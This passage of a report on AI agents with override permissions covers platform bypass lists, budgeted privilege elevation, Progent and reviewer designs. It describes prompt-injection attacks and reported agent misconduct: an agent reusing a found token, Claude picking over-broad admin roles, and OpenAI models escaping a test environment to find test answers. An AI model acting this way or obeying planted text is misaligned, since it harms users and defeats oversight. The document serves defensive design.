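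For each override, the log should include the agent's identity, the exact command, the rule waived, the event that triggered the override, and the result. If an entry contains only "approval bypassed", a reviewer can't tell whether the override was proper. The log should also include refused attempts, which may be the first sign that someone is trying to misuse the agent.

Revoking an agent's override permission has to take effect faster than the agent can act, and platforms differ widely in how long this takes. According to GitHub's *Push protection exemptions from repository settings* (2026), GitHub checks for exemptions from its leaked-password filter at each push, so removing one should affect the next push. On GitLab, a policy change committed directly can take up to ten minutes to take effect. Keeper, which sells software that controls administrator rights on company computers, says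 a new policy takes about 30 minutes to reach those computers unless someone refreshes it by hand. An agent running one command a second could run 1,800 commands in that time.

Removing the agent's permission may not stop work already under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can delegate a task to another agent, which may keep working after the first changes its plan. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that carelessly retiring an agent can leave its access in place. Tarn's off switch should therefore also cancel queued commands and end any authority the agent has passed on.

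### Why the limits belong outside the model

It would be unsafe for Tarn to put all ten parts into the agent's instructions and trust the agent to follow them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A conventional database can separate commands from data, so that it never executes a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, which may include its developer's instructions and an attacker's support ticket.

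Security engineers call a privileged program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because developers can reduce this risk but may never remove it. He advises assuming that an attacker who controls the text a model reads could do anything the agent's tools allow. The main protection should therefore be ordinary software that applies the same limits to those tools however persuasive the text is. These limits also help when there is no attacker, since one model on ToolPrivBench often used more authority than it needed even when told to prefer the least powerful tool.

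Tarn's deployment system should both check the limits and hold the database password. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP in which a separate custodian keeps the credentials, ties the user's approval to one exact operation and carries out that operation itself. An agent that never has the password can't reuse it for something else, whereas the PocketOS agent found a working token in a file and used it.

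A company can also limit what an agent's user may permit. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes settings that let a company centrally disable automatic command approval for employees who use GitHub Copilot tools, so a developer can't turn it on from her own laptop.

David C also repeats a simple proposal from an online discussion: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the maintenance agent opened a customer's ticket, it would lose its override until it restarted without the ticket. This would defeat many planted instructions, but it could also remove the override when the agent needs it. For example, if customers can write delivery notes that Tarn stores in the shipments table, an agent that has to read the table during an emergency would lose its override. Limiting what the override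 permits is less thorough, but it lets the agent keep working.

### Powers that no override should include

An agent could get around any definition of its override permission if it could change the approval policy, the list of exempt principals, its own permissions or the audit log.

An agent that can edit the policy, the list or its own permissions can take any action in two steps, by first removing the limit that forbids it. The other limits in the definition then hold only if the agent chooses not to change them. Control of the audit log doesn't expand what the agent can do, but it lets the agent delete the evidence that it exceeded its limits. If nobody approves an action beforehand, that evidence may be all a reviewer has.

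These powers can be hard to spot in a list of permissions. GitLab stores approval policies in a text file in a separate project, so an agent that can merge changes into that project controls the policy, whatever its role is called. GitHub lets administrators exempt accounts through its API, so an agent that has inherited an administrator's token could exempt itself or a second agent.

Microsoft blocks some of these powers in Entra, its identity service. An organisation can't make an agent a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator, or give it any role the organisation has designed itself. An agent also can't have permission to manage roles, and Microsoft says that even an administrator can't consent to it. Microsoft explains that many such powers "assume a human administrator with careful intent".

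The roles Microsoft allows agents to hold still include some powerful ones. An Exchange Administrator manages an organisation's email system, and a Customer LockBox Access Approver can approve requests from Microsoft's support staff to see the organisation's data. The second role would give an agent approval authority, so an organisation still has to decide for itself which roles are too powerful.

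Excluding these powers can delay repairs. If a faulty policy blocked every deployment at night, the agent could diagnose the problem but not fix it, and Tarn would have to wake an administrator, though the agent could have the correction ready for her. The delay seems worth accepting because a wrong change to the policy affects every later decision, not just one table.

### GitHub's exemptions for its coding agent

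GitHub's settings for its coding agent, Copilot, show how an exemption can outlive its reason. A repository can require a cryptographic signature on every commit (a saved set of changes), which shows who made it and that nobody has altered it since. Copilot couldn't sign commits, and GitHub disabled it in any repository with a rule it couldn't follow. In November 2025, GitHub let customers add Copilot to the bypass list of selected rulesets, so it could work in those repositories while people still had to sign.

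Exempting Copilot from the signing rule was better than dropping the rule for everyone. But a bypass entry applies to a whole ruleset, which can contain several rules. If the signing rule and the review requirement are in the same ruleset, exempting Copilot from one exempts it from both. To waive only signing, an administrator has to move that rule into its own ruleset.

The original reason for the exemption disappeared in April 2026, when GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* that the agent now signs every commit and works in repositories that require signatures. The announcement doesn't mention customers' existing exemptions. An administrator who added one in November has to remember why and remove it herself.

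An expiry date would have helped, but the administrator would have had to guess it. Copilot needed the exemption for about five months, so a 90-day limit would have been too short and a one-year limit about seven months too long. Administrators should therefore record the reason for an exemption and end it when that reason no longer applies. This exemption could have read "until Copilot can sign commits, with a review every 90 days". At each review, the administrator could have removed the exemption in a trial repository and checked whether GitHub still blocked the agent.

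She would have to do this for each rule separately. GitHub gave signing only as an example of a rule Copilot couldn't follow, so Copilot might still need an exemption from another rule.

In March 2026, GitHub introduced a riskier option for GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows, typically to test new code. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so by default, workflows wait for a person's approval when Copilot submits code. Because this wait delays the test results, GitHub announced a setting that removes it in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. Only a repository administrator can turn off the approval requirement.

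GitHub warns that without this approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach the passwords and tokens stored for workflows. GitHub says Copilot can't read these secrets in its own sessions, but a workflow that has them may run code Copilot wrote, such as a test, and that code could read them. An exemption from one rule can therefore give an agent powers that a different rule denies it. An administrator can reduce the danger by using the option only where workflows have no secrets and can't change the repository.

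Since May 2026, administrators have been able to exempt individual accounts, which makes it easier to define who holds the override permission. A bypass list entry for one service account exempts only that account, while an entry for a team also exempts anyone who joins the team later. If the entry is for a person's account, any agent that runs under that account is also exempt.

### How GitLab and Keeper handle agents

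GitLab's exemptions also came from automation that couldn't get past an approval rule. GitLab's design document, *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies* (sashi_kumar, 2025), explains that approval policies were blocking routine jobs, such as copying repositories and updating version numbers. Organisations responded with risky workarounds or removed the policy. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes the solution that arrived with release 18.2. In the design, when an automated account tries to push code directly to a protected branch, the server follows these steps:

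1. It checks whether an approval policy forbids the push. If none does, it accepts the code.
2. If a policy forbids the push, the server looks for the account or its access token on that policy's bypass list.
3. If it finds neither, it rejects the push.
4. If it finds one of them, it accepts the push and writes a log entry with the account or token and the branch.

The check meets the requirement for enforcement outside the model because nothing an agent writes in its commit can change the list. But the exemption is defined only by the account's ID, with no field for an expiry date, a limit on uses or a triggering condition.

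GitLab requires a person who bypasses a policy to give a reason, and the design stores it with the time and the branches involved, but its documentation describes no such step for service accounts. For an agent, a link to an incident that someone else opened would be more useful than a stated reason.

The setting may waive different requirements in practice than an administrator expects. An October 2025 bug report on GitLab describes an exempt service account that still needed approval when it proposed a change in a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request). The account could push the same kind of change straight to a protected branch without approval, even though colleagues were less likely to see the change first that way.

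Users also ask for wider exemptions. The GitLab request *Allow Merge Approval Policy bypass_settings to override protected branch push restrictions* would let accounts on the bypass list push to a branch even when a separate setting blocks everyone from pushing to it. If GitLab agreed, existing exemptions could become stronger without anyone at the customer company editing them. A definition that names the exact rule an agent may override would make such a change easier to notice.

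Keeper's *Agentic AI Privilege Elevation Policy* describes a product that treats an agent as a separate principal, so that the agent doesn't silently use its user's administrator rights. When the agent requests those rights, the company's policy can allow or deny the request. It can also require approval from an administrator or the user, a written reason, or an identity check with a one-time code. If a policy sets several requirements, the agent must meet all of them. Keeper logs every request that the policy covers, including those denied.

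Keeper can apply these rules only to programs it recognises as agents. It identifies known agents by their signatures and estimates from behaviour how likely other programs are to be agents. One example policy covers programs rated at least 90% likely to be agents, so it would not cover an unfamiliar agent rated 85%. A Tarn agent with a registered identity wouldn't depend on such an estimate. New policies start in a monitoring mode, which records requests without enforcing the controls. Once a company enforces the policy, users may be able to select "don't ask again" for some hours, so one careful approval can cover many later requests that nobody reads.

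### A definition for Tarn's maintenance agent

The definition below is an illustration that no organisation has tested. It covers one emergency, a damaged index on Tarn's shipments table. A database uses an index to find rows quickly, and staff can't look up parcels if this one is damaged. The database can rebuild the index from the table without changing any shipment data, but Tarn's policy requires two approvals and only one engineer is on call at night.

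| Part | Illustrative definition |
|---|---|
| Holder | The maintenance agent's own account, excluding its operator and any agent it delegates to |
| Rule waived | The two human approvals for a production change |
| Resources | Four named indexes on the shipments table |
| Class of action | Rebuilding an existing index with a fixed command, in which the agent supplies only the index's name |
| Triggering condition | The monitoring system has opened an incident for damage to that index, between 22:00 and 06:00 |
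| Duration | The rebuild must start within 30 minutes of the incident; the permission ends when Tarn has two engineers on call at night, and after 90 days at the latest |
| Number of uses | One rebuild per incident and two per night |
| Second party | The on-call engineer sees the command and has five minutes to cancel it; another engineer, who doesn't operate the agent, reviews it the next day |
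| Record | The agent's identity, the incident, the rule waived, the command, any cancellation and the result, plus all refused attempts |
| Means of revocation | Any on-call engineer can switch the override off; the deployment system checks the switch before each command and cancels anything in the queue |

The agent can't change the approval policy, the list of exempt principals, its own permissions or the audit log. It also can't edit the rules that determine when the monitoring system opens an incident, because then it could create its own emergencies.

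In a legitimate use of the override, the monitoring system detects damage to the index for tracking numbers at 2:10 and opens an incident. The agent examines the error, concludes that a rebuild will repair the index and files a request. The deployment system checks the account, the index, the incident, the time and the number of earlier uses, then alerts the on-call engineer. She doesn't cancel, so the rebuild starts at about 2:16. If the rebuild fails, the agent has used its one attempt and must return to the ordinary approval path, even if a second attempt would have worked.

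The five-minute delay is a weaker safeguard than approval, because the rebuild still goes ahead if the engineer sleeps through the alert. Tarn accepts this because an unnecessary rebuild does little harm, but it shouldn't accept the same arrangement for a deletion.

**A mistaken deletion.** During the same incident, the agent finds the column of old freight rates, decides that it is slowing the database and asks to delete it. The override doesn't cover deletions, so the request joins the ordinary queue. In the morning the second engineer remembers the invoicing job and refuses. The agent's judgement is as poor as before, but it can't act without approval. It also can't hide the deletion in its request for a rebuild, because the deployment system accepts only the four index names and writes the rest of the command itself.

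Suppose an attacker claims in a support ticket that the tracking index is damaged, and that the agent must rebuild it and delete the freight rates at once. The agent believes this and tries to skip approval for the rebuild. The monitoring system hasn't opened an incident, so the deployment system refuses and records the attempt. The deletion goes to the engineers. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so Tarn should have someone investigate these refusals promptly.

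The attacker could instead wait for a real incident or try to cause one. The planted text might then lead the agent to rebuild an index when it should have called an engineer. That could slow the database for a while, but the agent couldn't do it more than twice in a night. The override would not help the attacker delete shipment data.

This definition limits only the override, so other attacks remain possible. The agent can still read the production database, so a planted instruction might lead it to copy customer records into a reply. The instruction might also lead the agent to write a convincing request that a tired engineer approves. Tarn needs separate limits on what the agent may read and send.

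An override this narrow also leaves the agent little to decide. A short script could rebuild an index whenever the monitoring system opened an incident, and a misleading support ticket could not affect it. The agent is worth using only if it can tell when a rebuild is the wrong response, such as when the disk is failing. Tarn could compare the script and the agent on past incidents before granting any override.

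## Can override authority be rationed so that misuse stays bounded?

Tarn could define its override for index rebuilds tightly because it knew in advance which command the agent would need. For open-ended work, such as repairing whatever broke overnight, nobody can list the commands beforehand. An organisation could instead let the agent decide when it needs extra authority, deduct the authority it takes from a limited budget, and accept that the agent will sometimes use that budget badly. Researchers proposed such budgets for people long before proposing them for agents.

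### Charging people for exceptional access

In 2004, JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed rationing access to classified documents (Secrecy News, *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System*, 2004). The panel said the government should first decide how many secrets it can tolerate losing in a year, which has to be more than zero because every operation carries some risk. It should then let information flow more freely until the risk reaches that level. JASON argued that the existing system tried to minimise risk and that some military users were avoiding the system altogether.

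Risk was measured in tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day, according to the history in Parkinson and colleagues' paper on elastic least privilege. Riskier access would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quoted JASON's view that showing someone a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than handing over a paper copy.

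Later schemes charged for different things. The table follows Parkinson and colleagues' account.

| Scheme | What uses up the budget | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| JASON's risk tokens (2004) | Each access, priced by its risk, form and duration | The employee asks a manager for more |
| Budget-based access control (2010) | Exceptional access, priced by its risk and the employee's own risk score | The employer punishes the employee |
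| Budget-aware role-based access control (2012–13) | Each use of a permission, with a higher price for escalation | The system flags the employee for audit |

The 2012–13 scheme also charged more for powerful roles, so that people would choose weaker ones when those were enough. It set an infinite price on any escalation that separation of duties forbade.

Under these schemes, people doing ordinary work had to keep deciding whether each access was worth using part of their budget. With break-glass access, a doctor only has to give a reason, but a budget would also make her weigh this patient's record against those she might need next week. The designers of the 2012–13 scheme worried about that burden. They also found it hard to decide how much of the budget each task should use, and asked whether people would use up whatever was left before each budget period ended. Critics objected that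 budgets discourage people from getting access they need.

Parkinson and colleagues think agents avoid some of these problems. Software can compare prices before every action without getting tired, and a budget that refills continuously has no deadline by which it must be spent. But the system has to enforce an agent's budget, whereas the earlier schemes relied on fear of an audit.

### How elastic least privilege works

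Elastic least privilege is a rationed form of elevation. The agent starts with a baseline, a small amount of authority that doesn't count against the ration. The agent's owner sets an envelope, the most authority the agent can take without a policy change. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids some operations and combinations outright.

The ceiling in Parkinson and colleagues' examples uses Meta's rule that, within one session, an agent must not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. An agent with all three could read an attacker's instruction, collect private files and publish them.

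A component called the issuer controls the agent's credentials. When the agent asks for more authority, the process runs as follows:

1. The issuer refuses any request that goes outside the envelope or would breach the ceiling. It counts everything the agent has held since the session began, because the agent may still remember private data after losing access to it.
2. It calculates what all the agent's elevated authority would now cost per minute.
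3. If the budget could not support that cost for a set period, which is ten minutes in the examples, the issuer asks the owner.
4. Otherwise it grants a lease. More powerful authority gets a shorter one, such as 20 minutes for writing and 60 for reading.
5. It charges the budget until the lease expires or the agent gives the authority back. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

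The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. If the owner approves a request that the budget can't support, the issuer adds a top-up that the agent can spend only on that request.

The cost rate is

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term in the brackets for each piece of elevated authority. The weight w reflects power, and Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h makes repeated requests dearer. In the examples it starts at 1, and each earlier request adds 0.25, even if the issuer refused it. That surcharge halves every 30 minutes.

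The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, with s = 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the combination already present. With one of Meta's three properties present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, but the issuer refuses the request before that happens. Because s applies to everything the agent holds, adding one risky permission also raises the price of the others, so an agent can't save money by assembling a dangerous combination in small steps.

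If an agent needs the same elevation in task after task, an audit suggests adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides.

The agent also sees how much of its budget its authority uses up, including authority it holds but does not use. Parkinson and colleagues hope this will steer it towards weaker tools, but have not tested this. In the follow-up study on ToolPrivBench, labels showing each tool's power mainly delayed escalation on most models, although the labels were not tied to a budget.

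### Two simulated tasks

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with a coding agent on GitHub. They simulated both tasks below and chose the parameters to make the model's behaviour visible, so the results aren't evidence of how real agents behave.

The agent's user maintains a public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read issues (reports and requests from users) on the two public repositories. Anyone can write an issue, so every session starts with untrusted input. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute.

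The user asks the agent to fix a failing build in the user's own public repository. The agent takes read access to the code, at 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it has diagnosed the fault and asks for write access. Writing to a public repository opens an outside channel, so s rises to 3. Reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, but the surcharge for the recent request raises this to about 14. After another six minutes the agent has finished and gives up both permissions.

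The task uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units, and the agent holds write access for 6 minutes. Taking read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units. Releasing authority early accounts for most of the 147-unit reduction. An agent that took both permissions at the start but released them after the same 12 minutes would have used 144 units, so reading first accounts for only 51 units of the reduction.

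Later, the agent summarises issues in the other public repository. One issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the agent starts requesting read access to one private repository a minute. The session now combines untrusted input with sensitive data, so s is 3. The first private repository uses 3.5 units a minute, slightly more than the basic rate because the requests from the build fix still count. Once the agent has access to eight, they use a total of 49.3 units a minute.

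Four minutes after its first request for private code, the agent asks to open a public pull request, which would let it publish what it has read. The issuer refuses because that would complete the forbidden combination, and it would refuse even if the budget were larger.

The budget can't support a ninth private repository, so the issuer asks the owner and adds the next 21 requests to the same question. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that only involves summarising issues. That should look more suspicious than 22 separate prompts, though Parkinson and colleagues leave testing whether people notice to future studies. In the simulation nobody answers. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories, which the agent has held for 11 to 18 minutes each. When the agent tries again to publish, the issuer refuses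 because the session still contains private data.

### What the budget guarantees

Parkinson and colleagues measure exposure by multiplying the weight of each piece of elevated authority by the minutes the agent holds it. Over any period,

exposure ≤ starting budget + refill rate × minutes + approved top-ups

The bound holds because the agent can't use more units than it started with plus those it has since received, and each unit of exposure uses at least one, since s and h are never below 1. With a full budget of 600 and no top-ups, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units. That would allow 900 minutes of read access, spread over several repositories, or 300 minutes of write access. The limit for a day is 7,800 units, so an attacker with more time can get more access in total.

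Any metered budget would give this guarantee. The bound doesn't depend on the multiplier or the surcharges, although they usually make the agent use more of its budget than the minimum. In the simulated attack, the agent's exposure was about 117 units, while the bound for those 18 minutes was about 690.

The limit of eight repositories isn't guaranteed either. It depended on the agent keeping every repository open while it asked for the next. Suppose the agent needs only ten seconds to read a repository and gives up access before requesting another. With the same formulas and parameters, it could read all 48 private repositories in eight minutes, using about 160 units. The budget could support every request, so the issuer would never ask the owner. The agent would have read six times as many repositories, with an exposure of 8 units instead of 117.

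The ceiling would still stop the agent from publishing what it had read. But to limit how much private code the agent can see, the owner also needs a cap on the number of private repositories per session. Parkinson and colleagues say that researchers should study attacks such as splitting requests and finding the pattern of requests that obtains the most private data.

### When the guarantee fails

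The guarantee also assumes that the baseline stays within the ceiling, that the agent can act only through the issuer, that the labels on tools and data are correct, and that the issuer can revoke credentials quickly.

Parkinson and colleagues consider the assumption about routes the most demanding. The issuer can't count authority it didn't grant against the budget, so a budget would not have covered the token that the PocketOS agent found, and it doesn't cover rights that an agent inherits from an engineer. Zhou and Zhang add that one action can set off effects in other tools, agents and outside services. They describe systems that check browser requests or confine whole processes, which can catch routes that a check on tool calls misses.

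A wrong label can disable the ceiling. In the simulated attack, if the security staff had not labelled the public pull request as an outside channel, the issuer would have had no basis for refusing it. The agent already had at least four private repositories open, and more than 570 units remained in the budget. Parkinson and colleagues suggest having a language model propose labels and ordinary software check them against the tool's declared permissions and, where available, its code.

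Slow revocation lets exposure exceed the limit. GitHub can already issue tokens restricted to named repositories, but they last an hour, and ending them sooner requires live revocation or a proxy between the agent and the service. If the issuer in the simulation had used hour-long tokens that it couldn't revoke, the agent would have kept access to each private repository for an hour. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can also remain available after the agent loses access to its source.

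Even if all the assumptions hold, an attacker could plant an instruction that makes the agent waste its budget, leaving it unable to do legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues count this as a loss of availability, not a safety failure. It could still matter at Tarn if the agent ran out of budget on the night it was supposed to repair the tracking index.

### Why irreversible actions need consent each time

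Limiting exposure reduces harm when the damage builds up slowly or someone can repair it, but it does little when one quick action causes the whole loss.

Suppose Tarn let its maintenance agent take administrator rights over the production database, with a weight of 9 and a multiplier of 3. Holding these rights would use 27 units a minute. Deleting the column of old freight rates takes about a second, so it would use less than half a unit, which the budget would recover in about five seconds. Without a backup, the rates would be lost for good, and a disclosure can happen just as quickly.

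Raising the price of authority doesn't prevent misuse that nobody can undo, because any price low enough for the agent to afford a proper deletion also lets it afford an improper one. The issuer knows which authority the agent wants and how long it has held it, but not whether the invoicing job still reads the column to be deleted. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the ceiling forbid authority whose misuse can't be undone, or that each use of it require approval.

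The approval should cover one exact command rather than grant deletion rights for half an hour. These requests should be rare, so Tarn can give the approver the evidence and time to check each one. The permission prompts in the studies of human approval usually lacked these.

A budget can limit harm more directly if it counts effects instead of authority. Parkinson and colleagues mention a 2026 design called the Irreversibility Budget, which measures each effect by the loss that would remain. Someone has to estimate that loss in advance, which is easiest for payments. If a company's bank enforces a £1,000 daily limit on an agent's payments, those payments can't lose the company more than £1,000 a day. There is no comparable figure for the loss from a leaked diagnosis or a deleted record.

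### Progent: narrow automatically, widen with approval

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which actions an agent may take, without deducting them from a budget. Ordinary software checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent running under Progent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. A logic solver (a program that can prove whether a new policy would permit anything the old one didn't) finds that this expands the policy, so the change needs approval. When the agent later learns the user's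 Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that account. The solver confirms that this only narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change at once.

One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the instruction leads the model to propose an email permission, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

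Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with instructions planted in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, acted as the agent and also wrote the policies.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
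| Updates on, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before it read any of the attacker's text. The main result of 1.0% comes from the setting where Progent approved every expansion, so it doesn't measure how well people decide. The 0% result comes from assuming a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would refuse to add a malicious recipient or allow unrestricted payments. A busy user might do worse, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands.

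Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few requests to read. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with automatic approval. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy updates themselves, including planted instructions for the model to allow every tool. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even though Progent approved every expansion.

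*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because text that attackers put in tool results may lead an update to loosen the limits. Requiring approval for expansions prevents this only if the approver refuses the bad ones. The paper also objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that it checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an attack that only changes what the agent tells its user. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as steering an agent towards one of several hotels it may legitimately book.

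Progent would probably have handled the planted instruction on GitHub better than the budget did. There would have been no reason to include private repositories in a policy for summarising public issues, so the agent would have needed approval to open even one. Elastic least privilege let it open eight because the owner had put them all in the envelope. But the owner of an elastic agent gets fewer questions when a task needs something new.

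But Progent has no equivalent of a lease or a budget. A rule that lets the agent send the user a Slack message would also let it send a thousand, and an expansion approved at the start of a long task stays in force until an update narrows it. Tarn could combine the two approaches by requiring approval whenever the agent widens its policy and making each approved expansion a lease. It could test this combination on benchmarks like Shi and colleagues' before using it in production. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet built their issuer, so elastic least privilege has no comparable test results.

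## What is the case for confining agents to ordinary approval, and the case for letting them hold overrides?

Narrow definitions and budgets limit the harm an agent can do with an override, but an organisation first has to decide whether the agent should hold one. Some security bodies would let an agent request an exception and leave the decision to a person. Software platforms tend to favour a few narrow, declared overrides, while companies that sell coding agents want an AI reviewer to take over routine approvals.

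### The case for ordinary approval

An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, takes one of the strictest positions. An agent would have its own identity and never inherit a person's permissions. It would need human approval to change a configuration, reset a password, move money or alter anyone's access. In a bank, a payments agent could prepare a wire transfer or reconcile invoices, but it couldn't create a vendor, change an account number, approve a payment or release the money. An attacker who took control of the agent could submit a fraudulent payment request but couldn't release the money.

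The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand), describes a hypothetical company without this separation. The company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the log, which delays detection.

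An attacker may not need any technical skill. In another scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no authority over the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

Agents also act faster than people can check, and the threat of discipline doesn't deter them. On this view, a person should decide whether to override because a person can refuse and be held accountable for the decision.

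One objection to requiring human approval is that many people approve requests without reading them. The Five Eyes agencies partly answer this by recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which should produce few requests that need careful review. ISACA's list is harder to defend against this objection. A large IT department resets passwords and changes configurations all day, so requiring approval for each one could lead people to stop reading the requests.

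### The case for limited overrides

A company that refuses every override may end up with undeclared ones. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its restrictions switched off. A declared exemption for a few commands would have been safer, because the security team could have seen and removed it.

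Some rules also fit agents badly, as GitHub's signing rule did when Copilot couldn't sign its work. Other rules make sense but cause too much delay, which is why GitHub lets administrators run automated tests on Copilot's code without waiting for approval.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, includes companies' accounts of how they chose which actions to exempt from approval. Dayos, a business-software company, scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the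 remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. Dayos says the system saves $121,000 a year in software licences, but it doesn't report how often the agent makes mistakes.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies a similar idea to payments. Each month, before its payroll agent starts work, the human resources director issues a credential specifying which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details. The director approves these limits rather than each claim, so the credential works much like a lease with a spending cap.

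Critics of overrides worry that exemptions accumulate. The procurement agent in the Five Eyes scenario got broad access because the company wanted to reduce friction, and nobody reviewed that access afterwards. Expiry dates and regular reviews address this if someone carries them out. Terminal 3's arrangement is stronger because the director has to issue a new credential every month, so the agent's authority ends if the director forgets.

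### The case for an AI reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the working agent should not judge its own requests. Its developers trained it to finish tasks, so it may treat an approval rule as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve it without changing the working agent.

Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff's work. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The AI reviewer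 blocked all three. Anthropic selected these successes itself, but a tired engineer might approve actions like these.

An AI reviewer is also easier to keep in place than a strict human check. Anthropic says the payroll-software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

The main objection is that attackers can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues accept this and say they don't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees. They hope agents will eventually have the same permissions as employees, but write that "we do not live in that future today". In a footnote to their April 2026 post, they add that it might arrive as soon as late 2026.

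A test that July gave reason for caution. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, exploited an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. This shows how far a capable agent may go to finish a task, and Trębacz and colleagues want a separate reviewer to resist the pressure to finish. The test doesn't show how auto-review would have performed, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally apply.

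### When waiting does harm

The best argument for an override is that in an emergency, there may be nobody who can approve an action in time. If an intruder is using a stolen account at three in the morning, they keep their access while someone tries to wake an engineer.

For decades, computer systems have suspended accounts without human approval, usually after several failed login attempts. NIST includes this control in its catalogue of safeguards and notes that the lockouts are usually temporary, because an attacker could otherwise use them to shut people out.

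Automatic suspension can also go wrong on a large scale. In April 2025, users at many organisations were locked out of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, after false warnings that their credentials had leaked. Microsoft said it had mistakenly logged some of the tokens that keep users signed in, then accidentally generated the warnings when it cancelled those tokens as a precaution. Some customers had set their systems to block any account with such a warning, so the false warnings stopped people from working.

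Whether to suspend an account at once depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake. Let q be the probability that the alarm is genuine, D the damage an intruder does per minute, t the number of minutes before a person can respond, and W the cost of suspending an innocent user. Immediate suspension pays, on average, when

q × D × t > (1 − q) × W

Suppose an intruder at Tarn does £500 of damage a minute, the on-call engineer needs 20 minutes to respond, and a wrongful suspension costs £200 in lost work. Waiting for the engineer during a real attack costs £10,000, so suspending the account immediately is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being genuine. But if the account belongs to an engineer repairing a serious outage, a wrongful suspension might cost £20,000, and the alarm would need to be at least 67% likely to be genuine.

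These figures are invented, and the formula treats each account separately. Treating them separately can be misleading because, as the Entra incident shows, one faulty signal can flag hundreds of accounts at once, including those of the people who would fix the problem. Tarn could let its agent suspend a few accounts on its own and require a person's approval for any more. A real attack on hundreds of accounts would then do more damage while the agent waited for approval, but a false alarm couldn't shut down the company.

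As with the index rebuild, a fixed rule could handle reliable alarms. An agent needs the override only if it can judge uncertain alarms better than the rule, for example by noticing that a suspected intruder is an employee who has just landed in another country.

### Suspending access and granting it

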